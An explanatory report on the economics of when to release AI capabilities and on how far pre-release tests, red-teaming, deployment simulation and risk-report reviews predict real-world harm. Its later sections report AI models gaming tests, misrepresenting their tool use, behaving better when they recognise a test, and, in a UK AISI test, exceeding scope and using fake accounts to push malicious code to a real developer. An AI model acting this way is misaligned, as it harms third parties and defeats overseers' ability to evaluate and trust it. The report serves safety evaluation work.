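### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This seems odd at first, since a better technology seems like a reason to adopt it faster.

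This result comes from the last term of the condition. Damages grow with the technology's quality, because a model that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. Losses in a trapped sector therefore grow at rate $g_N$, and their present value is the first year's loss divided by $\rho - g_N$. That is 71 times the first year's loss at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. A short delay also gives up little of the technology's value when its growth rate is close to the planner's discount rate, because most of that value lies far in the future.

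Faster growth also favors earlier adoption, since the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. With the example's numbers, the condition implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. From about year 22, more sectors should be using the slower-growing technology, and by year 40 roughly 78% should be using it, against 30% for the faster-growing one. So when growth is faster, the safest sectors should start earlier and the dangerous ones should wait longer.

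The result depends on damages being large and growing with capability. If damages are smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. In the working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also modeled damages of a fixed size and again found that faster growth called for faster adoption. Whether damages grow with capability seems to depend on the type of harm. An attacker can probably do more damage with a model that is better at finding software flaws, but a fake sexual image that already fools everyone can't become much more convincing. However, a small chance of large damages is enough to lengthen the optimal wait, even if the expected damage is small.

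Private firms would adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a firm in a sector where damage would be four times output behaves as if the damage were twice output, and firms finish adopting more than a decade too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous sectors could be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax on using the technology slows every sector but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which in their version lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and keeps the others out until a set date. The regulator would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, which is part of what the planner is waiting to learn.

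### Learning only from use

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Gans formalizes this idea in a model with two periods. In each period, society chooses how widely to adopt the technology, from x = 0 (nobody) to x = 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, the technology is harmful and also does damage d. Because d is larger than b, nobody would keep a technology known to be harmful. A gain in the second period counts for δ times as much as the same gain in the first.

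The important assumption is that if the technology is harmful, the chance that people find out by the end of the first period equals x. If nobody uses it, they learn nothing, and if everybody uses it, they are certain to find out.

Take first a release that people can undo. Full adoption brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, people keep the technology if it has proved harmless and drop it otherwise. The total value is

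$$V = b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

Let b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. If the chance of harm is 30%, full adoption is worth 0.1 in the first period and 0.63 in the second, or +0.73 in total. If the chance is 40%, the first period loses 0.2 on average, so someone who could learn nothing from adopting would never adopt. But for someone who learns in the first period whether the capability is harmful, the second period is worth 0.54, so full adoption is still worth +0.34.

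Setting V to zero gives the highest chance of harm at which trying is worthwhile:

$$\mu = \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

With these numbers, the limit is about 49%, compared with 33% (b/d) when nobody can learn. Gans's 2024 draft has d − δb in the denominator, which would put the limit at 90%. This doesn't follow from his payoffs, since full adoption would lose about 1.6 at a 90% chance of harm.

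Now suppose that people can't undo adoption, so that whatever share adopts in the first period is stuck with the technology in the second. If no harm appears, everyone else adopts too. The value becomes

$$V(x) = (x+\delta)(b-\mu d) + \delta\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x)$$

The last term, the value of learning, is the product of the chance that the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this (x), the share of society not yet committed (1 − x) and the net loss that this share avoids. It is zero if everybody adopts, because they learn the truth too late to use it, and also if nobody adopts, because they learn nothing.

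At a 30% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption is about 59%, worth +0.28, compared with +0.19 for full adoption. At 40%, any adoption loses on average, so it is best not to adopt. With these payoffs, full adoption is best when the chance of harm is below about 21%, partial adoption is best from there to about 37.5%, and no adoption is best above that. At the 37.5% threshold, the best share drops abruptly from about 41% to zero.

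The draft mistakenly puts this upper limit at 42%. That is the limit for expanding after a first period without harm, which is an easier test to pass than whether the whole plan is worthwhile. At a 40% chance of harm, it would be wrong to start, but someone who had already released the technology to 36% of society and seen no harm would be right to expand. Gans (2025), the version published under the same title in *Economic Policy*, keeps the main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption and that reversibility strengthens the case.

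The table adds a laboratory that would detect harm 80% of the time during a one-period wait. The 80% is invented.

| | 30% chance of harm | 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn | Adopt fully, +0.19 | Don't adopt, 0 |
| Use reveals harm, reversible | Adopt fully, +0.73 | Adopt fully, +0.34 |
| Use reveals harm, irreversible | Adopt about 59%, +0.28 | Don't adopt, 0 |
| Laboratory reveals harm, irreversible | Wait, then adopt if clear, +0.52 | Wait, then adopt if clear, +0.40 |

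Whether to wait or try depends a lot on how often laboratory testing would catch harm. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30%, waiting beats the best partial release when testing would catch harm more than about 35% of the time. If adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is 40%, testing would have to catch harm about 72% of the time for waiting to beat trying. A mediocre test is therefore worth waiting for if a release is permanent, but often not if the developer can withdraw it.

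Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where laboratory conditions resemble the market, as with drugs and building codes, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A study can find direct effects, but it will mostly miss what happens once everybody has adjusted. He gives the example of schools, where AI makes assessment harder and may demotivate students, but over time also gives them new and personalised ways to learn. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, *Economic Policy*'s plain-language account of his work, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

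He also points out that measures to limit harm partly replace learning. The better people can cope with a harm, the less they need to know in advance whether it will come. Suppose better defences cut d from 3 to 2. At a 30% chance of harm, the value of full reversible adoption rises from 0.73 to 1.03, while the part of that value due to learning halves from 0.54 to 0.27.

### Learning from a limited test

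A developer can also learn by first releasing a system to a limited group of users. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this practice, known as beta testing, and cites as an example Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

In their model, a developer releases a system to n people out of a population of N in the first period, then decides whether to release it to everybody or withdraw it. The chance that the test produces information is

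$$\pi(n) = \left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha} \text{ if } n<\kappa, \qquad \pi(n)=1 \text{ if } n\geq\kappa$$

Here κ is the smallest number of testers that is certain to produce information, and α, which is less than 1, determines how the chance of an informative test rises with the number of testers. If α is one half, a test with 1% of κ testers has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test with 25% has a 50% chance. The first few testers therefore add the most to the chance. Even an informative test leaves some doubt, because the harms in a short test may differ from those in the long run.

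If the expected harm is small, the planner releases the system to everybody at once. Otherwise she chooses a test of size

$$n^* = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares the gain expected later from being able to release only if the results are good with the loss expected now from each additional tester. When α is one half, doubling Λ makes the best test four times as large, as long as it stays below κ.

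The developer's Λ is higher than the planner's because the developer bears little of the harm to other people and because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is more optimistic about how large the harm will be. So the developer wants to test on too many people or skip the test, and it will sometimes release a system that the planner would withdraw.

The usual economic remedy is to tax the developer for whatever harm occurs. This works if the developer and regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a system earns 5 per user, and the regulator expects it to do harm of 8 per user while the developer expects 2 (invented numbers). The developer expects to keep 3 after paying the tax, so it releases a system on which the regulator expects society to lose 3. A developer that expects no harm ignores the tax. Limited liability makes this worse, because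 a company can't pay more than it has.

The regulator could instead charge 8 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This would stop the full release. But getting the size of the test right is harder with a tax, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so overvalues the test. To correct for that, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. If it asks, the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

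Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a test of size $n^*$. After the test, the regulator either lets the developer release the system to everyone or makes the developer withdraw it. An optimistic developer will always run the largest test allowed, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic it is. The rule produces the best outcome in their model, even under limited liability.

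This result is weaker than it sounds because the paper measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the rule enforces the mistake. The argument is good evidence that limits work better than taxes when a regulator can't tell what a developer believes, but it can't show which of them is right about the harm.

The learning curve also favors small tests. Its slope is infinite at zero, so some testing is always worthwhile unless the test has a fixed cost. Learning about rare harms doesn't follow this curve. If a harm strikes one user in a million, the chance of observing it is 0.1% in a test on 1,000 people and about 10% in a test on 100,000. The first thousand testers provide hardly any more information than the next thousand. A small test will almost always miss a harm like the one in row E of the report's first example, which occurred once in a million uses and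 reversed the verdict.

Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Testing then has no value, so the regulator allows systems that look beneficial on average and forbids the rest. This seems too simple, because a partial release that nobody can undo may still reveal whether the rest of society should adopt the system, as Gans's 59% shows. But their approach does fit publishing a model's weights, since a developer can't publish them to only a tenth of the world.

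### When only the developer learns

In that model, everyone can see the results of beta testing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, instead assume that the developer learns privately as it develops the technology, while the regulator knows neither what the developer will learn nor how fast. They also assume that, at any given level of confidence, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule whose worst possible outcome is best, considering everything the developer might learn.

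The answer is to charge the developer a fixed fee to take part, then let it develop the technology without further charge up to a hard limit, where it must stop. Below the limit, the developer can respond to bad news as it chooses. Because it is more eager to develop the technology than the regulator is, any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the regulator stop.

The hard limit guards against what they call weak optimism. Suppose the developer will continue if it thinks the technology is at least 60% likely to be safe, while the regulator would want 90% (invented numbers). A long period without accidents raises the developer's confidence to 70%. It continues in good faith, although a regulator with the same information would stop. If the regulator relies on a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst case is that the developer learns nothing for a while, and then the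 absence of disaster leaves it just confident enough to keep going. The regulator's losses then have no upper bound.

If the regulator learns too, the best limit changes with the regulator's own belief. Growing evidence of safety can persuade the regulator to widen the sandbox and let the developer go further, but the limit can also tighten. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the limit should respond only to the regulator's belief, so a developer's growing confidence is no reason to relax it. A regulator with no independent way of learning would therefore have to keep the limit fixed.

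The limit that provides this protection sometimes also stops a developer that has strong evidence the technology is safe, even though both sides would gain from going further. This happens because no schedule of fees and taxes can reliably separate that developer from one that is only weakly optimistic. How often it happens depends on how much the regulator can see. If the regulator can see test results, the situation is closer to the one Guerreiro and colleagues describe, and there is less reason to hold back a system that has done well.

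### Whether no news is good news

In all of these models except the last, a period without a disaster should raise people's confidence by about the right amount. Acemoglu and Lensman use the phrase "no news is good news", which is true if a coming disaster could arrive at any time and everyone would notice it.

Many harms take time to appear. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 20% belief and λ = 0.1, the harm couldn't appear during the first eight years. Ten quiet years would then provide only two years of evidence, and the belief should fall to about 17% instead of 8%. If people would notice only half of the disasters, the evidence would be weaker still. An assessor who uses the standard equation here will grow confident much too quickly and release the capability to the dangerous sectors too early.

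The technology also changes during the wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves every year while λ stays fixed, so a quiet year with a weak version counts as much as a quiet year with a strong one. This is implausible for AI. If nobody uses a chatbot to attack a power grid for several years, that is weak evidence about a later model that can carry out the whole attack by itself. Quiet years are most informative about a capability that changes little, such as face-swapping in photographs.

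People's responses to bad news also affect later learning. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board (2026), in *Breaking Bad News*, model people who learn about a possibly harmful product from what happens to others. Telling people about harms helps early users avoid them, but fewer people are then harmed, so later users may have less to learn from. A fall in reported harm could mean that the product is safe or that wary people have stopped using it. They still find that full transparency is best for everyone when people learn only by observing their neighbours' harm. The possible loss of learning therefore doesn't excuse a developer for keeping quiet about incidents, but it is a reason to check how many people still use the product before concluding much from a fall in reported harm.

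### Whether harm appears in time to be undone

Gans's case for trying depends on use revealing harm before much more of it occurs. In his model, full adoption shows within one period whether there is harm. If adoption is reversible and a pessimist puts the chance of harm at 40%, the value of trying falls from +0.34 to zero when full adoption reveals a real harm only about 53% of the time. At lower detection rates, the pessimist is better off not starting. At a 30% chance of harm, adoption would be worthwhile even if nobody could learn anything from it.

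The harms that Gans and *Economic Policy* mention as hard to study in a laboratory are mostly slow ones. It may take years to tell whether education has suffered, and longer to agree that AI was the cause. Gans's argument requires that a harm appear only in use and that use reveal it quickly, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. The argument works better for harms such as a new way of getting round a model's safeguards, which users may find and publicise within days.

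The example of schools also shows that the two sides disagree less than their advice suggests. Gans uses education as an example of learning by doing. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as an example of irreversibility, because once schools rely on ChatGPT, it may be impossible to roll back its use, even after it is clear that students are learning less. Both may well be right. In that case, Gans's result for the irreversible case applies, which favours a partial release if the chance of harm is moderate and no release if it is high. A few school districts could try the system while others waited and learned from them. But each district would rather wait. Gans notes the same problem between countries, which can learn from adoption elsewhere and so have too little reason to experiment themselves.

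The value of adoption also depends on how much of it can be reversed. Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or not reversible at all, while Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half of the sectors would be unable to give the technology up. If the same is true of half the sectors in Gans's model, and the chance of harm is 40%, full adoption is worth −0.02 instead of +0.34, and even the best partial release gains less than 0.01. A developer's promise to withdraw a capability if it proves harmful is therefore worth less than it seems if half of its customers couldn't stop using it.

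Reversibility helps least when the first harm is enormous, because withdrawing a system limits only later damage. If d is 1,000 times b, the highest chance of harm at which trying is worthwhile falls from 49% to about 0.2%, even when adoption is perfectly reversible and use reveals everything. A developer would have to be about 99.8% sure that the capability was harmless before releasing it, and would have to get almost all of that confidence from the kind of laboratory evidence that Gans considers too narrow for most social harms.

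## What tests before release can and cannot predict

Before a release, a developer's laboratory evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, red-teaming and comparing the results with capability thresholds. These tests can show a good deal about a model and its safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence about how often something will go wrong once millions of people use the model.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and thresholds

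A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and it measures how many of them a model can do under test conditions. If a model fails even though testers have tried hard to get good performance from it, that is fair evidence that it lacks the capability. Success is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much further the capability goes. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably run research projects of several weeks on its own, but based this partly on the trend from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

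A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research are saturated.

Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully, can prove that a failure is possible. If red-teamers find no failures, a different team or more time might still have revealed one. Red-teamers can also try only the attacks they think of, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

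A model's failure rate under attack also does not predict its failure rate in use. OpenAI tests new models on what it calls Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations in which a model misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with what later happened in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts stayed at zero from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. These prompts are good for checking whether a model still makes its predecessors' mistakes, but they are a poor sample of what people ask.

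A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers use it to turn a test result into a decision, often when the result is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests hadn't shown that novices would succeed, which takes trials with human participants. Adding safeguards is sensible when a harm this severe can't be ruled out, but it doesn't show that the capability would do more harm than good, and the thresholds leave out benefits.

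A model can also cross a threshold while the risk remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. Developers also sometimes change their thresholds. The same *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, so a model that falls below a current threshold might have crossed the earlier version.

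Predictions from tests of safeguards also depend on the safeguards running after release. The blog post on Anthropic's report says that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier. Red-teaming a classifier before release wouldn't reveal that somebody would later leave part of the traffic unscreened.

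### The evaluation gap

Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". This is partly because capabilities are uneven. Leading models have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. An assessor who saw only the mathematics results could overestimate both how much the model would help an office worker and how much it would help a criminal.

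Models also exploit loopholes in tests, and Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common. A coding model that passes the automatic checks without fixing the program gets credit for a capability it may not have. Safety tests can instead understate a model's risks, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test or hide what it can do. An assessor therefore can't correct the results by lowering every score by a fixed amount, and has to know why the test and the real setting differ.

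### How many tests a rare harm needs

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a harm because the harm is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share p of conversations, and testers examine n conversations chosen at random from real use. The chance that they see no case at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, 30,000 test conversations have a 74% chance of missing it. Testers need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A billion conversations after release would contain about 10,000 cases, and a billion is not many given that Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems.

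| Harm occurs once in | Chance that 30,000 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically zero | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 74% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.7% | 30,000,000 | 100 |

The table also shows that if 30,000 random tests find no failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That still allows for almost 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. That many rude replies may not matter much, but even a hundred responses with working instructions for a nerve agent would.

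Seeing a harm once also isn't enough to estimate its rate precisely. If a harm appears once in 300,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 54,000. In this report's first example, the verdict on a capability changed when the rate of misuse rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. To distinguish rates that close together, testers need to see a harm many times.

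Testers can run fewer tests by sampling the kinds of conversation where they expect failures. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 fails, and all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry (both figures are invented). The failure rate among chemistry conversations is then 1 in 1,000, so testing 3,000 of them is as likely to reveal the harm as testing 300,000 random conversations, and dividing the chemistry rate by 100 gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for very rare failures. It works only if the testers are right about where the failures are, since 3,000 chemistry conversations would reveal none of the failures that occur in conversations about gardening.

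Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company had overlooked, so a larger sample from the sources it first searched would not have found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no others as serious.

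### Simulating a release

The sampling arithmetic assumes that test conversations resemble future use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to come closer to this by replaying past use. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
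3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a way of grading each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Another AI model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content and harassment to deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight, but they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

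The team registered its first set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes couldn't have influenced the second set, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

The study's best-known result concerns direction, meaning whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The simulation was right in 92% of comparable cases, and the hard prompts in 54%. These percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13, and they leave out every rate that moved by less than a factor of 1.5. The full set of comparable cases is less flattering to the simulation:

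| Cases compared | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All comparable rates | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 only, all comparable rates | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Large changes matter most, since misjudging the direction of a tiny one does a developer little harm. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so readers of a new forecast should expect a result nearer to 20 out of 27. For GPT-5.4, the only model with frozen predictions, the two methods did equally well overall, although the simulation got all four large changes right and the hard prompts got only two.

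The simulation has a clearer advantage in forecasting rates, because it produces them directly. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to judge whether a release is worthwhile when a factor of two would change the answer.

### Where the simulation failed

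The researchers also compared the simulation with the guess that each rate for GPT-5.4 would equal the rate for GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but did not beat the guess on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

This failure is less damning than it seems. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between the two models, which favors a guess of no change. That guess can never predict a new problem, and the simulation beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Still, a developer that releases a similar model every few months could learn much of what the simulation would show from last month's figures.

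The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than hard prompts do is also fairly thin. The forecasts made before the release did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. This raised the p-value to 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation.

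The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This misbehaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of the same size in a forecast of how often a model helps users with weapons could be disastrous.

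To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation. This should have removed any error caused by users asking the new model different things from the old one. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers suspect they had generated the replies through a different technical process from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect environment, their worst error would still have been about 2.5-fold.

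The method did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. They ran this test in hindsight, on a single, relatively common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. On the researchers' assumptions, this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000.

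### What old conversations leave out

Deployment simulation predicts how a model will behave in familiar uses. It relies on conversations people had with an older model, which include only what they thought that model could do. If a new model can carry out a whole cyberattack and its predecessor could not, few of the old conversations will contain a serious request for one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do. This severely limits its use for judging a new capability, because the method is most reliable when a new model differs little from the previous one.

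The sample also left out conversations with attached files and those held through OpenAI's business product, its coding tool or its programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Much automated misuse would probably go through the programming interface. Usage also shifts even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

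The method also doesn't measure effects on people. The grader assesses only the model's last reply, not whether the user believed a false statement, followed dangerous advice or came to depend on the chatbot. A model that is slightly too agreeable, as GPT-4o became after an update in 2025, may cause harm over many conversations that each look acceptable. The grader might also not count a phishing email as misbehaviour if it reads like an honest one. Even a perfect forecast of all 20 rates would therefore omit most of what an assessor needs to estimate net harm, including all of the benefit.

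Systems that act through tools are also hard to test realistically before release. An AI agent working on a company's software may issue hundreds of commands, each of which depends on files and services that have since changed. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast, as Anthropic's misconfigured security tests did. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a third model compare real sessions with simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original session, the matching code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network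 services.

Regulators usually have no access to a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Forecasts from public data are therefore useful as a rough outside check on a developer's figures, but not accurate enough to replace them.

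### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests, depending on the type, and misclassified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The giveaways were mostly simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The model classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

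In tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested, without being asked to, in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test. In real use, it did so in about 0.02% of cases. The reasoning also seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests doesn't help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests (invented figures). If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 1% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate of misbehaviour in use will be 4.8%. A million tests would measure the 1% very precisely and still understate the rate in use almost fivefold.

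It can be hard to tell whether a model behaves well in a test only because it has recognised the test. In one security test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they had better training or because they had recognised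 the test.

A model may behave well in a test because it was trained better or because it recognises the test, and its score is the same either way. Improvements from training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may disappear there.

A model that thinks a test is simulated might also look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely than it would against a real company. That doesn't seem to explain the Mythos 5 result, because the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

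### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers also combine their test results into arguments about overall risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section on misalignment, which it uses to mean models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The section relies on a series of linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

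In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

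The doubt about whether the methods would detect a high risk matters more than the agreement that the risk is low. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor starts with a 10% belief that the risk is high, and that the methods give a result of "low" in 95% of the cases where the risk really is low. If they would also give that result in 60% of the cases where the risk is high, a reassuring report lowers her belief only to about 7%. If they would do so in just 5% of those cases, her belief falls to about 0.6%. The report might read the same in both situations, but in the second, Anthropic would have been more likely to write something else if the danger had been real.

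Limited capability is also reassuring only about the current model, not the next one, and developers are finding it harder to establish as benchmarks saturate. Already in June, METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with its hardest tasks. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about what supports the conclusion, Anthropic will need much better evidence about alignment and safeguards by the time its models are capable enough for misalignment to be catastrophic. METR (2026) had raised part of this problem in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the company's evidence that the model was aligned.

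METR has also relied on evidence from after a model's release to reach a reassuring conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests since the release had found the model incapable of such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any major field.

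The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not adequately supported it. As in the economists' models, some of the evidence for it came from the quiet months after release, which count only to the extent that people would have noticed and reported such automation. METR (2026) now finds it more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals than to assess a single model at its public release. Regular assessments can include what people have learned from use since the last assessment, as well as models that a company uses internally before it sells them. They help less with an open-weight model, because only an assessment before publication can affect whether anyone gets it.

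## Controlled trials and the experts who predicted their results

Testing a model on biology questions can show that it answers them well, but not whether its answers will enable a person to do anything new. To find that out, researchers run uplift trials, which randomly assign people to work with AI or with only the internet.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If the most diligent students also used chatbots the most, a simple comparison would make chatbots look more helpful than they are. Assigning students at random spreads the diligent ones across both groups, so in a large enough trial the difference between the groups' results is the effect of the AI. The control group also provides the baseline needed to estimate marginal risk.

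An uplift trial, like other tests before release, provides little evidence about net harm, because most of the skills it tests are as useful to a medical student as to a terrorist.

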